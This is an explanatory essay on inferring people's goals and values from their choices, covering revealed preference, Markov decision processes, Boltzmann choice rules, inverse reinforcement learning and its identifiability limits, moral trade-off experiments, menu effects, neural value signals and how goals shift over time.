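# Inferring human goals from behaviour when values are multidimensional and shift over time

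## What does it mean to infer a person's goals from their choices?

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists do this when they forecast how drivers will respond to a new car tax. Psychologists study it as a skill that people use on one another all the time. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study it because they want machines to act on people's behalf, and nobody has managed to write down everything people want. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) make the usual argument that human values are complex and often conflict, and that a capable machine with a slightly wrong description of them could do a lot of damage. On this argument, it would be safer for the machine to start out uncertain about what people value and learn by watching them.

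Watching people's choices does not directly reveal what they want. A receipt shows that a customer bought the cheaper loaf, but not whether she likes it better, is short of money this week, or never saw the other one. People also care about several things at once, and how much each matters can shift within an afternoon or over a lifetime. Economists and computer scientists built their standard methods on the simpler assumption that a person ranks everything on one scale and that the ranking stays the same.

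### Preferences, values and goals

A preference is a particular person's ranking of one option above another at a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) identifies three features of preferences: they are evaluations rather than statements of fact, they belong to someone, and they compare options. For example, "the early shift is good" does not fully state a preference because it makes no comparison, while "the early shift is better" makes one but doesn't specify whose preference it is.

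Behind a preference there are usually several considerations. Suppose that Ana has to choose between two work shifts. Shift A scores 3 on pay and 1 on family time, while shift B scores 1 on pay and 3 on family time. Pay and family time are value dimensions, meaning separate things that Ana cares about and on which an option can score high or low. How much a dimension counts in her choice is its weight. Write w for the weight on pay and 1 − w for the weight on family time; the two together form her weight vector. The simplest way to get from scores to a ranking is to multiply each score by its weight and add up:

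U(A) = 3w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 2w

U(B) = 1w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 2w

If w is 0.7, shift A comes to 2.4 and shift B to 1.6, so Ana prefers A. If w is 0.3, the totals swap and she prefers B. Combining several scores into one number this way is called scalarisation.

A goal is the outcome a person is acting to bring about at a given moment, such as paying this month's rent, and one goal can serve several value dimensions. Distinguishing goals, preferences and values is useful in practice. Sarma and Hay borrow an example from negotiation theory in which one friend wants Indian food for dinner and the other wants Italian. Their preferences conflict, but the first friend mainly likes spice and the second mainly wants noodles. A Thai restaurant would suit them both, but an observer who recorded only their stated preferences would not find that option.

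In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. On this view, Ana prefers A to B if she takes A when she could have had B. Economists call this revealed preference. Its great appeal is that choices are public, so anyone can check them. It also provides a test of consistency. If Ana takes A when B is available, she should not on another occasion take B when A is also available.

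Most economists did not fully follow Samuelson, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and there are good objections to his view. Someone choosing a university course acts on beliefs about where it will lead as well as on preferences among the possible outcomes, so different combinations of wants and beliefs can produce the same choice. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as which lottery prize to win. The encyclopedia gives a further example in Erna, a polite dinner guest. When the fruit basket holds one last apple, she takes nothing, but when it holds an apple and an orange, she takes the apple. She fails the consistency test because she appears to have reversed her ranking of "apple" and "nothing", even though she has a steady dislike of taking the last piece. The reversal disappears once the observer adds politeness to the list of value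 dimensions, but the observer can't tell that politeness belongs there from a record of what Erna ate.

Choices are therefore better treated as evidence about preferences than as the preferences themselves. To infer preferences from this evidence, we need a model of how a person with given preferences would choose.

### A model of choice

Most real choices come in sequences, and the usual description of a sequence is the Markov decision process (MDP). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that joins the economic and the machine-learning work on this problem, set it out in the standard way. There is a set of states, which are the situations a person can be in, and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken. A reward function gives every situation or action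 a number, and stands for what the person is trying to achieve. Finally, a discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards the further off they lie. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of where it is likely to lead:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

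Here s is the present state, a the action, r the reward function, γ the discount factor and p the transition rule. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the best total a person can expect from s′ onwards. Ana's choice of a single shift is an MDP with one step, so Q is the weighted total calculated above. If tonight's shift affected which shifts she could get next week, the second term would matter too.

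A person who solved this problem perfectly would take the best action every time. Nobody does, or at least nobody looks as if they do, and so the standard model adds noise. In a noisy choice rule, better options are chosen more often but not always. The usual version is the Boltzmann rule, which economists know as the multinomial logit and computer scientists as the softmax:

P(a) = exp(U(a)/σ) / Σ exp(U(b)/σ)

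The sum runs over all the options b on offer, and σ is the noise parameter. As σ approaches zero the person almost always takes the best option; when σ is very large the choice is close to a lottery with equal chances. (Many papers use the inverse, 1/σ, and treat it as a measure of rationality.) In a sequence of choices, Q takes the place of U. With only two options the rule reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))/σ))

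which is the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Statisticians use it to rank sports teams from the results of matches. AI developers use it to turn people's judgements about which of two chatbot answers is better into a numerical score for answers.

The two totals affect the choice only through their difference. For Ana, with w at 0.7 and σ at 1, the difference is 0.8, and she picks shift A with probability 0.69. If w is 0.3 instead, the difference is −0.8 and the probability is 0.31.

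There are two accounts of where the noise comes from. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, usually assume that the person always takes the best option but sees things the observer does not. If every option carries a hidden bonus or penalty drawn at random from a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the Boltzmann formula follows exactly. In machine learning, the more common reading is that the person makes mistakes or likes to vary what they do. If Ana has a weight of 0.7 on pay and takes shift B one Tuesday, she may have had a reason the observer can't see, such as a sick child, or she may have made a mistake. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her, but both accounts give the same probabilities, so no number of shift records can show which is right.

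### Running the model backwards

The choice rule goes from weights to choices. Inference goes the other way, and the cleanest way to do it is Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a prior, which is a probability for each candidate weight before seeing anything. For each candidate, the choice rule says how probable the observed choices would have been; this is the likelihood. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results sum to one gives the posterior, the observer's updated probabilities:

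P(w | choices) ∝ P(w) × P(choice 1 | w) × P(choice 2 | w) × …

Suppose the observer considers only two possibilities for Ana, w = 0.7 and w = 0.3, and starts by treating them as equally likely. Ana then takes shift A. That choice has probability 0.69 if w is 0.7 and 0.31 if w is 0.3, so the probability that w is 0.7 rises from 0.5 to 0.69. Each A multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by about 2.2, and after three in a row the probability is about 0.92. Each B divides the odds by the same factor, so the order of her choices doesn't affect the result.

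Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the same idea to whole sequences of behaviour. It looks for the reward function that best explains the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the situation. In its driving example, a driver balances speed, distance from other cars and choice of lane, but would struggle to say how much weight each one gets. The person's weights are the unknowns, as w is for Ana.

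A typical algorithm of this family guesses some weights, solves the MDP to find how a person with those weights would behave, and compares the result with the recorded behaviour. If the real drivers covered fewer hilly kilometres than the simulated ones, it raises the penalty on hills and tries again until the totals match. Google has done this for route choice on 110 million trips, using a 360-million-parameter model that covers trade-offs among traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust, who believe this is the largest published application of IRL, report a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality.

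Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, assigns a probability to every candidate reward function, whereas other methods choose one. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), though, most of the non-Bayesian algorithms amount to picking the most probable reward function under some prior. In cognitive science, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people infer one another's goals in much the same way, by using a model of planning to work backward from actions to goals, which they called inverse planning.

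A program can infer people's goals instead of copying what they do because a correct reward function carries over to conditions that nobody has yet seen. Copying works only while circumstances stay the same. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation, so past sales could not show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how economists instead estimated what Danish car buyers wanted and then simulated the market under other taxes. In their simulations, a lower tax on cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut emissions.

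The inferred explanation may not be the right one, because many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell raised at the start of the field. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything, which makes every action equally good and therefore any behaviour optimal. The noisy choice rule excludes that case, since a person with no preferences would choose at random and most people plainly do not. Subtler cases remain. An Ana with w = 0.6 and σ = 0.5 picks shift A with probability 0.69, exactly like the Ana with w = 0.7 and σ = 1, and ten thousand choices between these two shifts would not tell them apart. Identifiability is the general question of whether enough data of a given kind would single out one explanation or leave several that fit equally well.

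When people make a sequence of choices, it is also unclear whether they chose an action for what they enjoy now or for what they expect to follow. Suppose Ana takes shift B on Fridays because Friday's B workers get first pick of next week's rota. An observer who doesn't know this rule can explain her behaviour perfectly by assuming she loves Friday evenings at home. But if the employer drops the rule, the observer will expect her to keep choosing shift B when her reason for doing so is gone. More generally, Rawat and Rust note that the logarithm of how often a person takes each action always works as a reward function that fits the record perfectly, but it mixes present rewards with expected future ones, so its predictions can fail in a new environment. Observing the same person under two sufficiently different sets of rules can remove much of this ambiguity.

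Some purposes don't require identifying a person's goals. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it learns from, judged by the expert's own unknown standard, even though it may never recover that standard. This is useful for building a self-driving car, but it doesn't help much with finding out what the driver cares about.

### Plans that go wrong

Everything so far assumes that the choice rule is roughly true. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that an IRL algorithm always needs some model of how behaviour follows from preferences, and that the real relationship is very complex in humans. The Boltzmann rule allows only for random slips at the moment of acting, but people also plan badly. They forget the key and walk back for it, or commit to a plan that cannot work.

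People infer goals surprisingly well, even when a plan fails. Children of 18 months will help an adult whose plan has just failed, so they must have some idea of what the adult was trying to do. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried to give a program the same ability. One of their tests uses a maze with three coloured gems, several locked doors and keys that each work once. The agent in the maze wants one of the gems, and the program has to infer which. In one run, the agent sets off with a single key, then turns back to fetch a second that it needs for another door. In another, it uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, when it should have collected two other keys first, and it never reaches the gem.

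The Boltzmann rule, which places the error in the choice of each action, handles the first run poorly. Under that rule, undoing an earlier step is a fairly likely slip, so walking back down the corridor is only weak evidence about the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put the error in the planning instead. Their model agent searches ahead for a limited, randomly varying amount, follows the most promising partial plan it found, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. To infer the goal, the program maintains a pool of hypotheses, each consisting of a gem and a partial plan for reaching it. With every new move, it extends the plans and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the move. Turning back for the second key is then strong evidence that the agent wants the blue gem, because only a plan for reaching that gem would include the key.

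The researchers asked eight people to watch ten runs, six of them clumsy or failed, and to guess the goal as each run unfolded. The planning model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human guess, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with Boltzmann noise. In the backtracking run, Bayesian IRL still favoured the yellow gem after the agent had turned round. With only eight participants, this was a pilot study, and a model can match human guesses without being right. The two models were closer in accuracy. A quarter of the way through a run, the planning model ranked the true gem first 74 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for Bayesian IRL. Three quarters of the way through, Bayesian IRL was ahead, by 80 per cent to 74. But the researchers had given it the full set of runs in advance, which no real observer could have. Without that advance access, its accuracy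 stayed at 33 per cent, the same as guessing at random among three gems.

The experiment is good evidence that modelling an agent's errors matters as much as modelling its goals. A program that allows only for slips in carrying out a plan will treat a bad plan as evidence of a different goal. The test was also easy in two respects, because each agent in the maze wanted only one gem and its goal never changed.

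### One scale and no change

The standard method makes both of those simplifications in a more general form. First, it assumes that everything a person cares about can be combined into a single number, with a fixed rate of exchange between the value dimensions. At w = 0.7, one extra point of pay makes up for two and a third points of family time, however little family time Ana has left. The assumption also rules out incomparability, where neither of two options is better but they are not equally good. It is convenient because a single number can be maximised, and because, as Arora and Doshi point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using a weighted sum of features greatly narrows an otherwise unmanageable search for the reward function. However, a person's choices may not reveal the separate weights.

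The second assumption is that the weights do not change. Rawat and Rust's formula for the probability of a whole record of behaviour uses one fixed set of unknowns for every choice in it. The formula therefore leaves out preference drift, meaning change over time in the preferences or weights that produce a person's choices. Three A's followed by three B's leave the observer of Ana at exactly even odds, just as six alternating choices would. Yet the first record might well come from someone whose priorities had changed, and a method built to track change would treat the two records differently. The assumption is convenient because every observation, however old, then counts as evidence about the same few numbers, so the estimate gets sharper as the record gets longer.

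## How do people weigh conflicting values against one another?

The weighted sum that turns Ana's scores for pay and family time into a preference is mathematically convenient, but it may not describe how she decides. Psychologists have several rival accounts of how people resolve conflicts between values. People may add up all the considerations on one scale, follow a rule that requires no adding, shift their attention between considerations until they favour one option strongly enough to choose it, or refuse to trade one value for another. These processes often lead to the same choice, but an observer who assumes the wrong process will misinterpret that choice.

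The standard account in economics and much of neuroscience is that people add up the values at stake. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, describes a common currency as a single continuous scale on which a person places every option, however different. The scale measures how much better one option is than another, as well as which is better. Its simplest form is a weighted sum, but value need not rise in proportion to the amount of a good, so a second free evening can be worth less to Ana than the first. Sripada argues on theoretical grounds that without a common scale, people would have to store a huge number of separate trade-offs between food, safety, leisure and money, and revise them whenever one of these goods changed.

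### The war dilemma

Some of the best behavioural evidence that people weigh values against one another comes from moral judgment, where many people would expect them not to. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, described an imaginary war that country A is certain to win. If A uses only conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die, all conscripts and about half from each side. If A bombs civilians in country B, who opposed the war, B will surrender sooner. Killing 4 million civilians would save almost all the soldiers. A can also choose any point in between, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. Participants had to say what they felt was morally right.

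Older dilemmas offer only all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to push a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save five workers. The psychologists Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene had suggested that in such cases an emotional alarm against harming innocent people conflicts with reasoning that counts lives, and that nothing can outweigh the alarm. If they were right, hardly anyone should feel that killing some of the civilians is best.

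Guzmán and colleagues recruited 1,745 American adults online. Each judged 21 versions of the dilemma, with between 2 and 7 million soldiers at risk and between 1.17 and 7 soldiers saved per civilian killed. They judged every version twice, once with unwilling soldiers and civilians and once when either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Seventy-one per cent of participants chose a compromise at least once. When a middle option was available, these participants chose it 58 per cent of the time, far too often to be explained by accidental responses. Another 367 people, or 21 per cent, gave the same extreme answer all 42 times.

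Compromises alone would prove little, since a person could pick middle options at random. The stronger evidence is that the judgments fitted together. Guzmán and colleagues checked them against the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences (GARP), which extends Samuelson's consistency test to a whole series of choices from changing menus. Suppose Ana's employer offers her two rotas each month, and write each rota as its score on pay followed by its score on family time:

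| Month | Rotas on offer | Ana takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | (5, 1) or (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| February | (4, 1) or (2, 3) | (4, 1) |

In January Ana chose (1, 3) over (5, 1), which is plainly better than (4, 1), so she must rank (1, 3) above (4, 1). In February she chose (4, 1) over (2, 3), which is plainly better than (1, 3), so she must rank (4, 1) above (1, 3). These rankings contradict each other. No fixed weight on pay could produce both choices either, because January's choice requires a weight of at most one third and February's requires at least one half. GARP rules out such contradictions, including those that appear only through a chain of several choices. If someone's choices satisfy GARP, a single unchanging ranking could have produced all of them.

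Over 21 scenarios, a person could commit up to 152 violations. The median was 61 for simulated people who answered at random, and 45 for simulated people who responded to the numbers as the participants did on average but were otherwise random. The real participants had a median of zero, and between 71 and 78 per cent of them had no violations, depending on the version of the story. Among compromisers, between 58 and 64 per cent had no violations, and about nine in ten had seven or fewer.

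The researchers also estimated the weights behind the average answers. With slight rounding, the rule that fitted best was

v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

where c is the number of civilians spared, s the number of soldiers saved and α the weight on civilians. When nobody had wanted the war, α was 0.61. It rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. The square roots matter because they make each further life of the same kind add a little less. In the opening dilemma, the rule with α at 0.61 recommends sparing about 2 million civilians and saving about 2.9 million soldiers. A plain weighted sum with the same weight would spare every civilian, because one civilian counts for 0.61 and the 1.5 soldiers whom that death would save count for only 0.585. At a rate of two soldiers per civilian it would sacrifice every one of them. When the rate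 of exchange is fixed, a plain weighted sum never favours a compromise over both extremes.

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind contains a moral trade-off system, which builds a temporary ranking for the situation at hand, finds the best available option and then lets the ranking fade. They argue that conscious reasoning could not do this, because a participant would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. Greene objected in a published letter that his theory never denied that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that his theory still lacks a mechanism for compromises that are consistent with one another.

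Guzmán and colleagues are right that random compromise cannot explain the data, but consistent choices do not establish how people made them. Their claim that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that respect GARP is too strong. Someone who always sacrificed half of the civilians would also respect GARP, apart from effects of rounding, because that rule picks the same options as maximising the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. The rule cannot explain all of the data, since the share of soldiers that people wanted to save rose as each civilian death saved more of them. Still, some of the participants who look like careful optimisers may have been following it.

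### Deciding without adding up

People can also choose without combining the value dimensions. Under a lexicographic rule, they pick the option that does best on the most important dimension and look at the next one only to break a tie. The priority heuristic is similar, but people move to the next dimension unless the difference on the first is large enough. Under elimination by aspects, people discard every option that falls short on the most important feature, then every option that falls short on the next, until one is left. Psychologists call these rules non-compensatory because strength on one dimension cannot make up for weakness on another. If Ana puts family time first, she takes shift B however much shift A pays.

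These rules take much less effort than a full calculation, and Hayden (2025) points out in *Compare first, evaluate later* that they usually lead to almost the same choices. This makes them practical to use but hard for an observer to detect.

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people often use such rules because they have no alternative. They imagine a university choosing between two candidates for a research and teaching post. One has the stronger citation record (62 against 40 on a standard index), and the other has the better teaching ratings (7 out of 10 against 4). A committee can compare the candidates as researchers or as teachers, but Walasek and Brown argue that it has no further scale of academic quality on which 22 citation points could outweigh 3 teaching points. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which the amount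 people paid for relief from pain depended strongly on how much money they had available. They argue that a fixed scale covering both pain and money should have made the exchange easy. However, people with more cash might sensibly pay more even if they had such a scale.

If people have only rankings on each dimension to work with, inconsistency is hard to avoid. Walasek and Brown give an example with three apartments:

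| | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Rent | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Size | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

A person who counts the dimensions on which each apartment wins prefers apartment 1 to apartment 2, apartment 2 to apartment 3, and apartment 3 to apartment 1. This is the paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet found in voting, with value dimensions in place of voters. Counting wins cannot explain people's choices in the war dilemma. Of any two options, one saves more soldiers and the other spares more civilians, so they always tie, yet people responded to how many soldiers each civilian death would save. People can therefore use amounts as well as ranks, at least when they see the numbers side by side.

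Sripada accepts that shortcuts are everywhere but thinks people first use value to choose which shortcut to take. People tend to rely on one or two dimensions when those are enough to find a good option, and to weigh more when they are not. He cites experiments by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths in which a model that learned how much each strategy was worth, balancing accuracy against time, explained people's choice of strategy better than three simpler models. The common currency may therefore survive as a theory of the mind, but it is less useful to an observer of Ana, who can't infer from a weight that guides her choice of shortcut how much pay she would accept to give up an evening with her family.

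People who refuse to trade one value for another can make the same choices as people who follow a lexicographic rule, but for a different reason. A sacred value is one that a person treats as not open to exchange, and a taboo trade-off sets such a value against something ordinary like money. According to *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* (2025), people who see a decision as a moral one generally avoid weighing values against each other, because their image of themselves as moral people is at stake. The same people may take office pens home if it does not occur to them that this is a moral decision. The paper also notes that real dilemmas rarely come with explicit death tolls like those in the war dilemma. Compromise may therefore be less common in ordinary life than among Guzmán's participants, whose task consisted of trade-offs.

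People accept breaking some moral rules for enough money. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025) describes experiments in which a stranger offers someone a large sum, such as a million dollars, to paint a neighbour's house blue without asking. A substantial proportion of participants thought it acceptable to take the money if it was enough to compensate the neighbour. They were more willing to break the rule when they heard that the neighbour was reasonable and likely to agree. A model in which people imagine what the parties would have agreed to fitted these judgments better than models that add up benefits or apply fixed rules. However, the right to decide the colour of a house is a mild case, so these results are weak evidence about whether people would accept money to compromise the values they hold most firmly.

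### Choices that depend on the menu

Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. A weaker condition, called regularity, requires only that adding an option not make an existing one more popular. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) recounts that even regularity failed when Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto tested decoys, which are options clearly worse than one of the others. Adding a decoy can draw people towards the option that beats it, which is called the attraction effect.

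*Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent* (2025) reports the attraction effect in decisions about who should get a ventilator. When members of the public chose between patients A and B, 37 per cent chose B. When the researchers added a decoy patient, whom almost nobody chose, B's share rose to 49 per cent. Under the Boltzmann rule, it should have stayed at about 37. When the scarce resource was the drug remdesivir, the rise was only four points and not statistically significant. These figures exclude people who failed an attention check, so carelessness is not a good explanation. Clinicians also showed the attraction effect.

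In the compromise effect, an option gains support when a new alternative makes it the middle one. *Swipe now, regret later?* (2025) found this effect among participants who imagined paying in cash. Adding a third option raised the share choosing one thermos bottle from 48 to 64 per cent and the share choosing one box of chocolates from 45 to 71 per cent. It found no such effect for credit card payments, and the ventilator study found none either. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* (2025) found that the attraction effect appears in proportion to how well the decoy's presence predicts which option is good. People may therefore be treating the available options as information about quality, which would be sensible in many shops.

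A third pattern, the similarity effect, shows how a person with steady values could produce such results. Suppose job candidate A has the better personality, candidate B has the better work ethic, and employers choose each about half the time. If a third candidate who closely resembles A applies, employers still choose B about half the time and split their other choices between A and the new candidate.

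Decision field theory, which Sripada uses to explain this result, assumes that a person attends to one value dimension at a time. While attention rests on personality, A and the newcomer both gain support, and while it rests on work ethic only B does. Support builds up until one candidate reaches a threshold. Because A and the newcomer always gain together, chance decides between them, and they split the occasions on which personality wins. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, write the process as

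P(t) = S P(t − 1) + V(t)

where P(t) lists the support for each option at step t, V(t) lists the options' scores on whichever dimension has the person's attention, and S makes old support fade and lets rival options suppress one another. Leaving S aside, if Ana attends to pay 70 per cent of the time, shift A gains 2.4 points per step on average and shift B gains 1.6. Those are the totals that the weighted sum gave earlier, but her weight on pay has become the share of her attention that pay receives. Zhang and colleagues also give habitual actions a head start. Their simulations reproduced known patterns of habit in three learning tasks, which shows that the idea is workable, though not that people decide this way.

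Decision times offer some evidence that people weigh values against one another. In *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues (2024) used moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to at least five intuitive concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They asked 75 students to make 160 quick choices between these concerns, such as whether it is better to treat everyone equally or to put family before oneself. A model in which evidence for an option builds up until the person chooses closely reproduced both the choices and the decision times. Evidence built up more slowly when a student valued the two concerns about equally than when they valued one much more. It also built up faster for choices between a student's top two concerns than for choices between the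 second and third.

The students had also rated the five concerns in a questionnaire, and they picked the concern they had rated higher in only 64 per cent of their quick choices. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.5, so roughly three in four pairs of concerns came out in the same order. The result was similar among 700 British adults. In two smaller experiments, neither counting tones nor drinking alcohol weakened the match between ratings and choices, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the quick choices are intuitive. One likely reason for the gap is that people can rate everything highly in a questionnaire, while a forced choice makes them put one concern above another. But a forced choice also rules out compromise, which most people in the war dilemma used when they could.

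### One value signal in the brain?

Supporters of a common scale have looked for it in the brain. In scans, activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the value of food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes. Sripada adds that this activity predicts how much of one good people will trade for another. Many researchers have given a central role to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes that contains some neurons whose firing rates vary with the overall value of an option.

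Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, deny that neurons in that region or any other have the specific job of encoding value. Brain activity could correlate with value even if the brain never computed it. For example, Walasek and Brown mention a rule that considers only the dimension on which the options differ most, and its choices can be close enough to a value-maximiser's to produce such a correlation. Hayden and Niv also point to learning methods that strengthen or weaken tendencies to act in certain ways without storing what each action is worth. Sripada replies that these methods still use a total reward to decide which tendencies to strengthen, so they rely on a common currency during learning, if not at the moment of choice.

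Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, recorded 322 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys as they chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and probability of delivery. Each drink had a separate coloured bar for each attribute, so the researchers could see which attribute a monkey was looking at. Only about 10 per cent of the neurons at any time encoded the combined value of the chosen drink, while 20 to 30 per cent encoded just one attribute. A neuron's response to the bar in view was weaker when the matching bar of the other drink was better, as one would expect if the brain compares sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability. Hayden takes this as evidence that the brain compares first and evaluates later, though he grants that nobody has identified the step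 that turns separate comparisons into one choice.

Experiments that interfere with the region have not settled the dispute. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that shutting down one part of it left choices unchanged, whereas *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) concludes that the region helps to compare values. The behaviour of Perkins and Rich's monkeys may be more useful for goal inference. Their choices fitted a weighted sum of sweetness and probability very well, which shows that behaviour can reflect steady trade-offs even when few of the recorded neurons encode that sum.

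### Reading weights off choices

If people use a common scale, an observer can estimate their weights by varying the rate of exchange, as Guzmán and colleagues did, but must also model correctly how the values combine. Suppose a participant chooses a compromise both when each civilian death saves 1.5 soldiers and when it saves 3. An observer who assumes a plain weighted sum can explain a compromise only if the options tie, which requires a weight on civilians of 0.6 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. The observer would then mistake a change in the available options for a change in the participant's values. The weights may also depend on the situation. The same people gave civilians more weight once they learned that the soldiers had volunteered, so weights estimated from one scenario would have mispredicted their choices in the other.

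When someone follows a non-compensatory rule, fitted weights can describe their past choices well but still predict new ones badly. If Ana always puts family time first, a weight of 0.3 on pay fits her record of taking shift B. But that weight also implies that she would switch to shift A if its pay score rose above about 5.7, which she would never do. Her responses to offers well outside the usual range would reveal the mistake.

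If attention drives the choice, the estimated weight reflects both how much a dimension matters to Ana and how often something draws her attention to it. A rota that prints the wages in large type could raise her apparent weight on pay. Records of where she looked, how long she took to decide and which options she turned down would help to separate the two. Someone who observed the ventilator choices without knowing about the decoy would see a clear majority for patient A in one group and an even split in the other, and might conclude that the groups had different values.

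Refusal to trade one value for another is the hardest case, because no finite weight describes it. In the war dilemma, participants could save at most seven soldiers for each civilian sacrificed. A participant who spared the civilians every time may have refused to trade lives at all, or may have counted one civilian as worth ten soldiers. Researchers could distinguish these by offering to save more soldiers per civilian, but *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) observes that some comparisons feel like taboo trade-offs that people resist making explicitly, and people who feel this way may not answer.

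## How much, and how fast, do people's values and goals change?

An estimate of Ana's weights helps to predict her next choice only if the weights still hold when she makes it. Both her goals and her values can change in the meantime. At noon she is hungry and looks for lunch, and at one o'clock she has eaten and goes back to work. Her goal has changed, but she cares about food as much as before and will look for lunch again tomorrow. If she has a child and her weight on pay falls permanently from 0.7 to 0.3, one of her values has changed, and she will make different choices about shifts, holidays and where to live.

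Economists have often tried to explain changes in behaviour without assuming that values change. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* recounts George Stigler and Gary Becker's argument that changes in prices, incomes and other circumstances could explain any change in what people consume. On their approach, Ana's preferences stay the same after the birth, and she takes more evenings off because childcare is expensive. To find out whether preferences themselves change, researchers have to follow the same people over time, and their results depend heavily on how long they wait.

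### Changing goals from one minute to the next

In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022) had 192 people play an online game in which instructions changed the goal between rounds. In each of 160 rounds, players chose one of two pictures, which could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. The probabilities drifted, so players had to keep learning. When the goal was to seek reward, a gold circle won a point and a black one didn't affect the score. In the other rounds, the goal was to avoid punishment, so a black circle lost a point and only gold circles had no effect. The current value of each circle stayed on the screen while players decided, and the goal switched in about 42 per cent of rounds.

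Players mixed three strategies. The first, which psychologists call model-based, is to learn which picture tends to produce which circle and use only what matters for the current goal. The second, called model-free, is to repeat choices that won points and drop choices that lost them, whatever the current instruction. Sharp and colleagues named the third goal perseveration. A player using it learns as much about the pictures as a model-based player but always chases gold and always avoids black. For example, if a picture produced a black circle in the last round, this player avoids it even if the goal was and still is to seek reward, which makes the black circle harmless.

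People perseverated more in avoiding punishment than in seeking reward. In rounds just after a switch, the estimated effect of perseveration was 0.33 for punishment and 0.11 for reward, though the reward estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Players also put more model-based effort into seeking reward when reward rounds were common, but did not clearly adjust when punishment rounds were common. Perseverating on punishment may be a sensible way to save effort. In simulations, a fully model-based player earned about 40 per cent more than one who perseverated on both goals, but a player who perseverated only on punishment avoided it just as well as the model-based player. Chronic worriers may also have perseverated more, but this result did not survive a strict correction for the number of tests.

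Someone who saw only the choices in this game would conclude that players still wanted to avoid black circles when the circles carried no penalty. The researchers knew otherwise because they had set the goals. A person's behaviour can therefore change later than their goal, or not change at all, even when they can see the new goal.

### Hungry people and busy people

Bodily needs shift what people choose over a few hours. In *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, people gave taste more weight than health even when they were not hungry, but hunger increased the difference. Hungry people also looked more at tasty foods, which made them more likely to choose those foods. Choices made before and after lunch therefore come from different weight vectors.

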